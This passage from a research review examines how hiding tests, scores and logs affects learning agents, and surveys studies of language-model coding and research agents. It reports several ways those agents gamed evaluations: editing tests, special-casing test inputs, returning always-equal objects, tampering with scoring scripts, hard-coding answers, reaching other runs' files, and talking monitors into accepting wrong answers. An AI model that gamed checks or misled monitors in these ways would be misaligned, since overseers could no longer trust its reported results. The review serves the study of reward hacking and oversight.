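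A developer can test whether a policy uses a proxy by manually changing only the proxy. Raising P by one unit changes the action by 0.8 in the policy fitted without S, and by nothing after averaging. If P has a legitimate use, the developer learns more by comparing P's weights when the policy is fitted with and without S. In the last column of the earlier table, P's weight is 0.5 with S present and 1.3 with S deleted, so 0.8 of the 1.3 comes from P standing in for S.

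Low accuracy is reassuring only if the predictor was good enough, since a larger network or a longer history might recover a signal that a small model missed. An average can also hide occasional leaks. If one observation in twenty reveals the signal exactly and the rest reveal nothing, the predictor explains only 5% of the variance, yet a policy could follow the signal perfectly in those cases. A developer should look at the most accurate individual predictions as well as the average. The records also cover only the situations that some earlier policy reached, so an agent that can open files or run commands may obtain information that isn't in them.

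## When does the agent need the signal to do the task?

Hiding a signal that an agent can't infer from anything else also hides whatever the signal revealed about the task. For example, a coding agent can't directly observe whether a program is correct. It reads text, and a test log may be the only text that helps it locate the fault.

Researchers call this partial observability. The state of an environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next, and the agent observes only part of it. The best policy then usually depends on the history of observations and actions, which the agent can condense into a belief state, such as a probability for each possible state. A running score can supply much of the evidence for these beliefs. For example, the policies of Byrd and colleagues used only past rewards and actions as input.

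### When an observation has no value

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent gains from an observation. These are causal graphs whose points represent decisions, utilities (the quantities the agent maximizes) or ordinary variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding, so hiding a signal means deleting its arrow. The signal has value if deleting the arrow lowers the utility that the best possible policy can achieve.

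Sometimes the graph alone shows that a signal has no value. Let D be the decision, X the observation, and U the utilities that D can affect. X is worthless to an optimal agent if

X ⊥ U | D and the agent's other observations

where ⊥ means that the graph makes X and U independent. Once the agent knows its other observations and its own action, X then carries no further information about U. To check this, an analyst follows every path between X and U, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C). A collider (A → B ← C) blocks a path unless the agent knows the collider or one of its effects.

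In one example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The school affects grades through the quality of education, while gender has no effect. Race influences which school a student attends, so the best predictions depend on race even though the model never sees it. Hiding the school would prevent this, but it would also remove the only useful input.

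The test covers only outcomes the agent can still change. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) requires the observation to carry information about a utility the agent can influence. A count of points already won is therefore useless to the agent unless it helps predict the points still to come.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if an open path remains, the observation is valuable in at least one system with the same graph, though it may have no value in others.

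### An error log that points to the bug

Suppose a program has one bug, which is equally likely to be in any of four functions. The agent can rewrite one function before the final tests, and rewriting the faulty one always fixes the program. An error log contains the name of one function, which is the faulty one 90% of the time and otherwise one of the other three at random. The log also shows that the program is failing, so it gives the agent information about its grade as well as the bug's location.

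With the log, the agent's best policy is to rewrite the function named in it, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 25% when the agent has to guess without the log. The log helps because the location of the bug affects both the log and the grade, which leaves an open path between them (log ← location of the bug → grade). If the agent could see the location directly, that path would be blocked and the log would not improve its success rate.

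A second source of evidence makes the log less valuable. Suppose the agent's own debugging run identifies the right function 80% of the time, with errors independent of the log's. Hiding the log now lowers success from 90% to 80%. With these numbers, the debugging run doesn't help an agent that has the log, because the log is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. This is true even though the path from the debugging run to the grade is open.

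These calculations measure how much a signal helps the agent maximize its objective, which may differ from the task. Suppose the log also prints the expected outputs, and the agent can use its one edit to copy them into the program. The program would then pass every final test, but the agent wouldn't have fixed any bugs. The table leaves out the debugging run and assumes that every bug makes the same number of tests fail.

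| What the log shows | Highest pass rate | Programs actually repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Function name and expected outputs | 100% | 0% |
| Function name only | 90% | 90% |
| Number of failed tests only | 25% | 25% |
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |

A developer should hide the expected outputs from an agent that is rewarded for passing tests, because the agent can use them to pass. The function name is worth leaving visible. How much worse real coding agents perform without their logs depends on what other information they can get, so developers have to measure the effect.

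Most agents also make many decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the graphical test to this case if the diagram is "soluble", which roughly means that a later decision never lacks relevant information that was available to an earlier one. An agent with perfect memory meets this condition, but a coding agent that loses old output from its prompt may not. A progress log can then be valuable purely as a memory aid. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) works towards a test for agents that don't meet the condition.

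### Rewarding an agent for what it believes

Some proposed reward schemes work only if the agent can see its progress. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that should push diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view. If its reward depends on the diamonds it sees in the goal area, it earns the most by filling its view with fakes.

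One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps the agent's model of the world predict future observations, because the agent can later clear the fakes from its view. But a belief can't contain information that is missing from the agent's history, so in an uncertain environment the remedy works only if observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. In the error-log example, an agent that rewrites the named function and sees no further test results is 90% confident of success whether or not it succeeded, so a reward based on that belief would be the same in both cases.

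Everitt and colleagues also point out that letting the agent and the reward function share observations has an advantage, because an agent that corrupts a shared observation loses information it may need. If the reward function has a separate input, the agent can corrupt that input and keep its own observations intact. Giving a grader a separate input can therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper if the agent can reach that input.

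### When the expert saw more than the imitator

An expert may act on information that an imitator never receives. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver who hears a horn when the imitator has only cameras. More training can't close this gap because, as *RAIL* (2026) explains, if two situations look the same to the imitator, it has to choose actions with the same probabilities in both, even if the expert acts differently. There is no gap if the extra information doesn't change how the expert acts, given what the imitator can see.

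An expert who already knows the answer may also never demonstrate how to find it. A programmer who knows where the bug is won't run the debugger. An imitator trained on recordings of that programmer would learn to rewrite each of the four functions a quarter of the time and would succeed in 25% of cases, compared with 80% if it ran the debugger. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of navigation models that search for objects, varies what the expert knows instead of what the imitator sees. It compares an expert that knows where the object is and plans a route to it with one that has to search room by room.

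Missing information doesn't always prevent imitation, though. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a graphical condition for imitating a single action X whose outcome Y nobody recorded, which is the one-action version of the rule that removed the compass from the maze robot's inputs. The analyst deletes the arrows leaving X and looks for a set Z of the imitator's observations that blocks every remaining path between X and Y. If one exists, the imitator can copy the expert's action probabilities given Z. If none exists, no policy calculated from the recordings can match the expert in every system with that graph.

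One example uses drone recordings of highway traffic. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, Z, but not the tail light L of the car in front, which the driver watches when choosing the acceleration X.

- **Passes:** Z → L, Z → X, L → X, Z → Y, X → Y
- **Fails:** the same arrows, plus L → Y

In the first graph, the light (L) affects the outcome (Y) only through the driver's action (X). The positions and speeds (Z) block every path that remains after the analyst deletes X → Y, so the imitator only needs to accelerate as often as the driver did at each value of Z. In the second graph, the light also affects the outcome directly, and the path X ← L → Y stays open because the imitator can't see L.

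Imitation can fail badly in the second graph. Suppose Z and L are each 0 or 1, and L is equally likely to be either value whatever Z is. The right action is 1 if Z and L are equal and 0 otherwise. The expert sees both and always earns a reward of 1. For each value of Z, the expert chooses each action half the time. An imitator that sees only Z and reproduces these probabilities perfectly earns 0.5 on average.

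Even with information missing, the imitator can sometimes do better with fewer inputs. In another version, the drone also records whether a car on the left brakes. The braking is a collider, like the compass, because it depends on both the hidden tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the imitator's and the expert's outcome distributions by summing the absolute differences in probability. The gap was 0.2937 when the imitator used the left car's braking and 0.0018 when it didn't.

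The graphical condition is strict because it requires success in every system with the same graph. In the maze experiments by Tagor and colleagues, the expert used the robot's orientation but the imitator could not observe it, so the full condition was not met. Yet in the medium-sized maze, their best policy, given a window of recent observations and actions, slightly outperformed the expert, which reached the goal in 87.6% of attempts. In the large maze, windows of one to ten steps worked best, and most methods did significantly worse with no history or with 100 steps.

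Developers who mask nuisance variables may also mask something the expert uses. To guard against this, Pfrommer and colleagues set the starting state at random and record what the expert does. They keep an observation if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that observation and to the expert's actions soon afterwards, and mask it otherwise. This doesn't require asking the expert questions or knowing the causal graph. They prove that the procedure doesn't remove an observation that influences the expert, assuming, among other things, that the expert responds only to information derived from the underlying state and that the causal graph doesn't change over time. The procedure may leave some nuisance variables in place, and it can't restore information that nobody recorded.

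### Noise that lasts longer than one action

Some hidden influences are unknown to the expert too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls a hidden confounder privileged information if the expert can see it and confounding noise if the expert can't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, give the example of a pilot flying a small drone in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone off course and is still blowing when the pilot acts again, so it causes part of the correlation between the recorded positions and movements.

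In a simple model, let s be the drone's distance to the right of its intended line and a its recorded sideways movement. The pilot tries to correct half the distance at each step, and each gust u lasts for two steps:

a(t) = −0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1)

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)

The gusts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The gust u(t−1) has already pushed the drone, so it is part of s(t), and it still affects a(t). In a long recording, s(t) has variance 4 and its covariance with the gusts in a(t) is 1. Regressing a(t) on s(t) gives a coefficient of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, so the cloned policy corrects half as strongly as the pilot. In the same wind, its position has variance 8 instead of 4.

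Deleting inputs can't remove this bias, because the position is the only input and the pilot needs it. Adding the previous position as a second input amplifies the bias, as the bus passenger's stop bell did. The weight on the current position becomes +0.07, which has the wrong sign, and the weight on the previous position is −0.43.

Swamy and colleagues contrast this with de Haan and colleagues' experiments, in which the learner could observe everything that influenced the expert. A mask was enough to fix the brake-light problem because the pedestrian was still visible, but no mask can separate the wind from the drone's position.

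### Using an earlier state as an instrument

Although the previous position is harmful as an input, it can help in another role. Economists use an instrumental variable to pick out variation in an input that has nothing to do with the confounder. The instrument has to meet three conditions, and the previous position s(t−1) meets them all:

- It must be related to the input. The drone's previous position helps to determine its current one.
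- It must be independent of the confounder. The drone reached s(t−1) before the gust u(t−1) began.
- It must affect the outcome only through the input. The pilot responds to the current position, not the previous one.

The analyst first predicts s(t) from s(t−1). Their covariance is 3 and the variance of s(t−1) is 4, so the prediction is 0.75 s(t−1). The analyst then regresses a(t) on this prediction instead of on s(t). The coefficient is −0.5, which matches the pilot's true rule, because the predicted position does not depend on the gusts that affect a(t). During flight, the finished policy needs only the current position.

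Swamy and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks with two algorithms. DoubIL first trains a policy by ordinary cloning of the expert, which leaves it biased. From each recorded state, it then uses that policy and a simulator to generate a next state, and trains a second policy to map the simulated state to the expert's recorded next action. The same gust therefore no longer affects both the state and the action. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy against an adversary that predicts the policy's remaining error from the earlier state alone. When the adversary can't predict any of that error, the policy satisfies the same condition as the two-step regression.

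The method assumes that the noise is added to the expert's action and that the developer knows how long the noise lasts. The performance guarantee also assumes that the expert is deterministic and that the noise has the same distribution after training. The guarantee weakens as the noise lasts longer, because the instrument has to come from further back in time and predicts the current state less well.

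The researchers tested both algorithms on a simulated moon lander, a running robot and a four-legged robot, adding noise that affected two successive actions. Both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than plain cloning did. With enough data, they also nearly matched the expert's performance in the two robot tasks. A large difference between the cloned and corrected policies in some state suggests that the noise has a strong effect there.

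### Longer noise and better-informed experts

If each gust in the drone example lasts three steps, u(t−2) affects both s(t−1) and a(t), so the previous position is no longer a valid instrument. Plain regression then gives about −0.16, using the previous position as the instrument gives −0.34, and using the position two steps back gives the correct −0.5.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose a test for choosing how far back to go for an instrument in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*. For each earlier state, they estimate the policy with that state as the instrument and check whether the remaining error in the action is independent of the state. They use the first state that passes. In the three kinds of task that Swamy and colleagues used, the test eventually chose correctly more than 80% of the time under every noise distribution, and about 90% of the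 time in the two robot tasks. The test can't work in a linear system where all the noise is normally distributed, such as the drone example with normally distributed gusts, because every candidate passes. Zeng and colleagues also warn that performance may suffer if the pattern of confounding changes over time.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers settings that combine persistent noise with an expert who knows more than the imitator. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasonal demand, which the data set omits. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know, also affect the recorded prices. The imitator should infer demand from past prices but ignore the effect of the costs.

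The DML-IL algorithm uses the history up to k steps ago, where k is large enough that the noise at that point is independent of the current noise. A learned model uses this older history to generate what might have happened in the last k steps, and the policy learns to predict the expert's action from the generated history. The older history serves as the instrument and also contains clues about what the expert knew.

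With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL performed better than the alternatives in the ticket task and in three simulated robot tasks. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but couldn't infer the expert's extra information. In the ticket task, plain cloning and a version that used history without correcting for noise both performed close to a random policy. More history helped only when the algorithm also corrected for the noise. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL lost most of its advantage over ResiduIL in the ticket task, because history that old revealed little about current demand.

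Shao and colleagues acknowledge that developers generally can't verify k from the data, although independence tests can check it indirectly. They also consider the method unsuitable for much of healthcare, where hidden influences often don't simply add to the action. A developer who can ask the expert what to do in each recorded situation doesn't need an instrument, because the wind doesn't affect the expert's answers.

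## What happens when coding and research agents lose sight of tests and scores?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, several groups measured how language-model agents behave when they see more or less of the tests and scores used to judge their work. All of these studies used models that were already trained, unlike the work by Park and colleagues, which masked the score in Pong during training. They therefore show how access affects a trained agent's behaviour, but not what the agent would have learned if the tests had been hidden during training.

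### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that a program can pass only by violating the written instructions. They used a language model to alter the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, so that the tests contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, for example, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 is changed to expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, the test file requires both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original human fix still passed, which left 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench supplied another 103.

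The instructions told the agents to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The eight models date from 2025, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful today than the rates.

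The agents cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They special-cased the tests, which means recognizing a test's input and returning whatever that test expects.
- They returned an object that reports itself equal to anything, so that comparisons with 4 and with 5 both succeed.
- They counted how often the test called the function and gave a different answer the second time.

When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four cheating methods.

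### Reading the tests and changing them

Zhong and colleagues let SWE-bench agents read and edit the tests by default, and also ran them with read-only tests and with hidden tests. In the read-only condition, the researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so edits had no effect.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks. It worked especially well for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. It did not stop agents from special-casing the tests or using an object that compares as equal to everything, because both methods require only reading the tests.

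Hiding the tests may reduce honest passes by somewhat less than the drop suggests. Zhong and colleagues had a language model search for cheating among solutions that passed the original tasks with visible tests. They read some of the flagged cases, and most were real cheats. Some of the passes that disappeared when the tests were hidden may therefore have been cheats too.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tried the opposite restriction. They limited what each agent could read but let it edit everything in its workspace, including the script that calculated its score. The agents worked on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences.

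With no restrictions, agents tampered with the scoring script in about half the runs and never tried to read the test data during training. Blocking access to the test data therefore left half the runs compromised. Calculating the score with a clean copy of the script, stored outside the workspace, reduced successful tampering to zero. This increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

A scripted attacker that used both routes defeated each defence alone, but not both together. The agents ran on two small, older models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen, so the rate of one half can't be used to predict how current systems would behave. The file-access log recorded no attempts to read test data, but it could have missed reads by programs that the agent started separately.

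### Lost opportunity or changed disposition?

An agent is unlikely to pass a wrong test that it can't see. In the one-off example, a program must return 5 for f(2) to pass, although the task calls for 4. Without seeing the test, the agent doesn't know which input has the wrong answer or what that answer is. Zhong and colleagues report that when tests were hidden, most of the few passes came from programs written to accommodate unexpected tests in general.

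The cheating rate is the share of tasks that give the agent an opportunity to cheat, multiplied by the share of those opportunities it takes. Suppose an agent can cheat on every task while the tests are visible and does so on half of them. Hiding the tests removes almost all of those opportunities, so the rate falls to almost zero even if the agent would still take half of any it got. The near-zero rate in ImpossibleBench therefore reflects lost opportunity and is no evidence that the agent has become less inclined to cheat. Hiding the tests doesn't change the model's parameters, so its old cheating rate should return once the tests are visible again.

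Changing the instructions is more informative about an agent's disposition to cheat, because the agent still has the opportunity. On the conflicting contest problems, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, it had a much weaker effect, reducing cheating from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a task by flagging it for a human. This reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 could still see and exploit the tests, but mostly didn't. However, behavior that changes this much with the wording of a prompt may not persist under a different prompt.

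A developer could test whether hiding tests changes what a model learns by training one copy with visible tests and another with hidden tests, then giving both copies impossible tasks with visible tests. If the copy trained with hidden tests cheated less, the difference would come from training, because both copies had the same opportunity to cheat. Park and colleagues' Pong experiment used this design.

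### More attempts bring more passes and more cheating

The agents in ImpossibleBench could submit up to ten times, and after each failed submission they saw which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

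Whether this trade is worthwhile depends partly on q, the share of tasks with a faulty test. Per 100 tasks, repeated submissions add 3(1 − q) passes and 5q cheats, which are equal when q is 37.5%. If 5% of tasks have a faulty test, repeated submissions add about 2.9 passes and 0.25 cheats. This calculation gives a pass and a cheat equal weight, but a program that only appears to work can do far more harm than one extra success does good. It also assumes that the agent never cheats on solvable tasks. Capping the number of submissions is one way to limit the extra cheating.

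The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of extra attempts. The language models that Kwon and colleagues tested improved over repeated attempts almost regardless of the rewards they were shown, so extra attempts may account for some of the change here too. That result may not fully apply, because a report of failed tests contains more information than a number and the models in ImpossibleBench were generally larger. Zhong and colleagues classify their setting as in-context reward hacking, a 2024 term for a model gaming its reward while in use, without further training.

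### Showing the old tests and hiding the new ones

A developer can also show some tests and hide others. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested this with chains of 20 consecutive change requests, built from the histories of 140 real Python projects. After each request, hidden tests checked whether the new feature worked and whether earlier features still did.

In one experiment, researchers asked an agent to add a feature to code that had passed the tests for every earlier request. Either the project's developers or the agent itself had written that code. The researchers ran each condition with and without the earlier tests in the project folder, and always hid the tests for the new feature.

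GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 both had success rates 4 to 5 percentage points higher when they could see the old tests, whether agents or humans had written the code. Without the tests, they already succeeded in roughly 93% to 95% of cases, so seeing the tests removed a large share of the remaining failures. The gap in success between agent-built and human-built code barely changed, shifting by −0.4 to +1.5 points across four models, with every confidence interval including zero. The researchers don't interpret the change in success for the other two models because technical differences between the runs affected it.

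The old tests let the agent see when a change broke an earlier feature and learn names and conventions that the next hidden tests relied on. For example, an old test that calls `load(path, strict=True)` shows that the project uses an option named `strict`. Part of the gain therefore comes from information missing from the request.

Agents also had less reason to exploit the visible tests here than in ImpossibleBench. The code already passed them, so the agent only had to avoid breaking it, and they contained no answers for the new feature. It is therefore reasonable to show agents the tests for existing behaviour and hide those for the change in progress. But Cuadron and Gupta measured only success, so the experiment can't show whether agents exploited the old tests.

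### What agents do without a verdict

The main experiment in the same study withheld all the hidden tests and their results, so the agents worked through all 20 requests without learning whether any had succeeded. Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, even though they completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests within them.

Without outside tests, the agents wrote their own and reported a request as finished once those tests passed. Cuadron and Gupta found that passing them barely lowered the chance of an error. Agents' own tests can also reject good code, so they don't easily replace the official ones. When four models wrote test suites from the request alone, the correct human-written program passed only 30% to 56% of the suites.

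The researchers recovered part of the loss by telling the agent, after each failed request, only that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code. This raised completion from 51% to 59% of chains. It also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points, perhaps because the agent had to search for the fault without knowing where it was.

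Naming the failed tests made repairs more efficient. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round with the names achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. A test's name helps to locate the fault. Naming a hidden test also reveals less than printing its expected answer, and printing answers was the problem in the next study.

### Expected answers in a failure report

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) let agents improve a program without supervision. The program had to identify which verses of the Quran appeared in an imperfect speech transcript, divide the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that were not recitations. The agent changed the program, ran a scoring script it was not allowed to edit, and kept the change if the score improved. Each run lasted up to 30 experiments or one hour. The score is the sum of three kinds of error,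 so lower is better. A program that does nothing scores 2.0.

The researchers compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and ran each agent three times. In the first study, the script scored the program on the same recordings the agent was using to improve it, and printed the expected verse numbers in its failure report. Codex averaged a score of 0.007, and Claude Code averaged 0.078.

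Much of Codex's advantage came from memorization. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program checked for a specific garbled transcript and returned its verse number directly. After 13 experiments, about when Claude Code stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044.

For the second study, the researchers made four changes together:

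- They set aside 107 of the 258 recordings for a final test and let the agents optimize on the other 151.
- They removed the expected verse numbers from the failure report.
- They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorized answers would not transfer to it.
- They gave each run a separate copy of the project, without the history of other runs.

The final programs no longer contained any hard-coded verse numbers. The table compares each program's score on the recordings used for optimization with its score on the held-out ones.

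| Run | Optimized recordings | Held-out recordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

The average gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, but a single mistake explains most of the difference. The held-out set contained only two recordings that were not recitations, and the second Codex program accepted one of them, which added a penalty of 0.5 to its score. Without that penalty, Codex's average gap would be about 0.065. On the other two parts of the score, finding and separating the verses, Codex did better than Claude Code on the held-out recordings, at 0.085 against 0.121 (lower is better).

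The experiment can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorization. Removing the expected answers took away what Codex had memorized, and the held-out set made memorization useless for the final score. Telling the agents about that set may also have changed how they understood the task. Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies only what the agents are told, which would help separate these explanations.

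Codex kept optimizing hard. In two of the three runs, it continued for 20 and 22 experiments and again reached about 0.008 on the visible recordings, nearly as low as when it could memorize verse numbers. The extra tuning seems to have been largely wasted but to have done little harm. The count of hard-coded numbers may miss subtler memorization. In the first study, one Codex program fitted a single recording with a rule that depended on certain words being absent, which requires no verse number.

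Some agents also found information that the researchers had not meant to provide. During an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run used the project's shared version history to read logs from the first study and Claude Code's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and started again with separate copies. Removing a file from an agent's folder therefore doesn't hide it if the agent can still reach another copy.

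### What held-out tests miss

Held-out tests reveal memorization only when the memorized answers fail on them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how often this happens. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI 154 hard contest problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they set aside 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. The test cases were sound for 145 problems. For the other nine, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem.

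On the sound problems, no program with hard-coded answers passed every held-out test, but three programs by Claude Code passed all the visible and held-out tests with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. A typical shortcut in this benchmark tries every possibility for small inputs and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. The held-out cases came from the same pool as the visible ones, so if 0 is usually right on the visible cases, it is usually right on the held-out ones too. Held-out recordings of an expert driver didn't expose the brake-light rule for the same reason.

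Held-out tests can also miss failed attempts to cheat. Claude Code hard-coded answers for three of the sound problems, and at least two of those programs didn't pass the visible tests. A developer who looks for programs that pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones would overlook them. In another case, Gemini edited the testing script, which also removed its time limit, but submitted a correct program, so no test of the program could reveal the edit.

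Honest attempts sometimes fail held-out tests too. Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven involved reward hacking, three used shortcuts, and the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

Gabor and colleagues had more success detecting reward hacking with a language model that read the finished program. On the problems that were sound, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as they know, missed no reward hacking. This result may not carry over to larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Some monitors accepted an agent's explanation that a wrong answer was needed for compatibility with older code.

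In EvilGenie, the agents had full access to the visible tests and didn't know about the held-out ones. Held-out tests used this way detect some dependence on visible answers but don't prevent it.

### Where exploitation begins

A visible, imperfect scorer doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on 38 tasks. They asked the agents to reach a passing score and neither invited nor prohibited hacking. A language model then read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had exploited the evaluation.

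The rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrow tasks that required a specific piece of software. One open-ended task asked the agent to build the evaluation that would certify a model, and the scorer accepted whatever result that evaluation reported. A typical narrow task asked for a faster encryption routine.

Agents in both groups could read the scorer, and the narrow tasks had weaknesses too. Some scorers ran a program once without timing it and then timed it on the same data, so the program could store its first answer and return it almost instantly. Few agents exploited this. Being able to see the scorer therefore can't by itself explain the tenfold difference. The open-ended tasks gave agents more influence over the evidence for their own success, but the two groups also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate a cause.

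In a separate test where agents were told to evade reviewers, detailed feedback led to more undetected exploits than a generic rejection did. Huang and colleagues caution that the detailed feedback combined the decision, an explanation and the history of attempts, so they can't attribute the difference to the explanation.

They also used a language-model judge to find when agents working under ordinary instructions first showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. The judge found such a moment in 51 of 57 runs with reward hacking, typically about 70% of the way through. It linked 27 of these moments to something the agent had observed, such as exposed test labels or a permissive scoring rule, and 24 to the agent's own reasoning.

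Hiding the labels might have prevented some of the 27 cases, but nobody reran these tasks without them, and an agent that misses one weakness can find another later. For the other 24 cases, the judge identified no observation that a developer could have removed. Reward-seeking can begin even when an agent sees no score, label or test, because language models can infer what a grader probably rewards.

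## Can a model pursue its grader without seeing the score?

A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 post wrote that an agent without direct access to its rewards during training "seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer". The commenter was proposing clearer terminology and gave this only as an example sentence, without evidence. The idea is reasonable for a game-playing network that starts with no knowledge. Such a network can't learn to read a score display that never appears in its input, and it can't learn from the game that a training process is scoring its play.

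A language model starts with far more knowledge. Its training text includes reinforcement learning textbooks, papers about reward hacking and discussions of unit tests, so it can guess how somebody will grade its answer. Unlike the statistical proxies discussed earlier, this knowledge is in the model's parameters, so removing information from the prompt doesn't remove it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skipped" without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may also do honest work because it believes that honest work earns reward.

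### How training can strengthen a guess about the grader

A policy-gradient update makes every word of a successful attempt more likely, including any words about how the answer will be graded. Suppose a model writes about grading in 20% of its attempts at a question. Those attempts pass 60% of the time, because thinking about hidden tests leads the model to handle unusual inputs, and the other attempts pass 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.52, so the advantage averages +0.08 for attempts that mention grading and −0.02 for the rest. Training therefore makes reasoning about grading more common, even though the model never sees a score. If both kinds of attempt passed equally often, training would have no average effect on the habit.

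In this example the habit improves the code. It does harm when the grader rewards something the developer didn't intend, because the same reasoning then leads the model away from the task.

Training doesn't correct a model's reliance on accurate guesses about the grader, because the grader's output is the reward. Wrong guesses lose reward, but this may teach the model to guess better rather than to stop guessing. The usual remedy for reliance on a proxy is to add training cases where the proxy and the real goal diverge. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail here for the same reason.

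In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this kind of reasoning grew during part of the training of its model o3. The study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. Metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In one test about falsifying logs, it increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

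But written reasoning is an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A model that is aware of a grader also may not act on that awareness. In another of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

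### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning to change what a model believes about its grader. For each claim they wanted the target model to believe, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world where the claim is true. The researchers then trained the target model to predict the text of these documents. The documents described what various parties prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the target model might simply have imitated that behavior.

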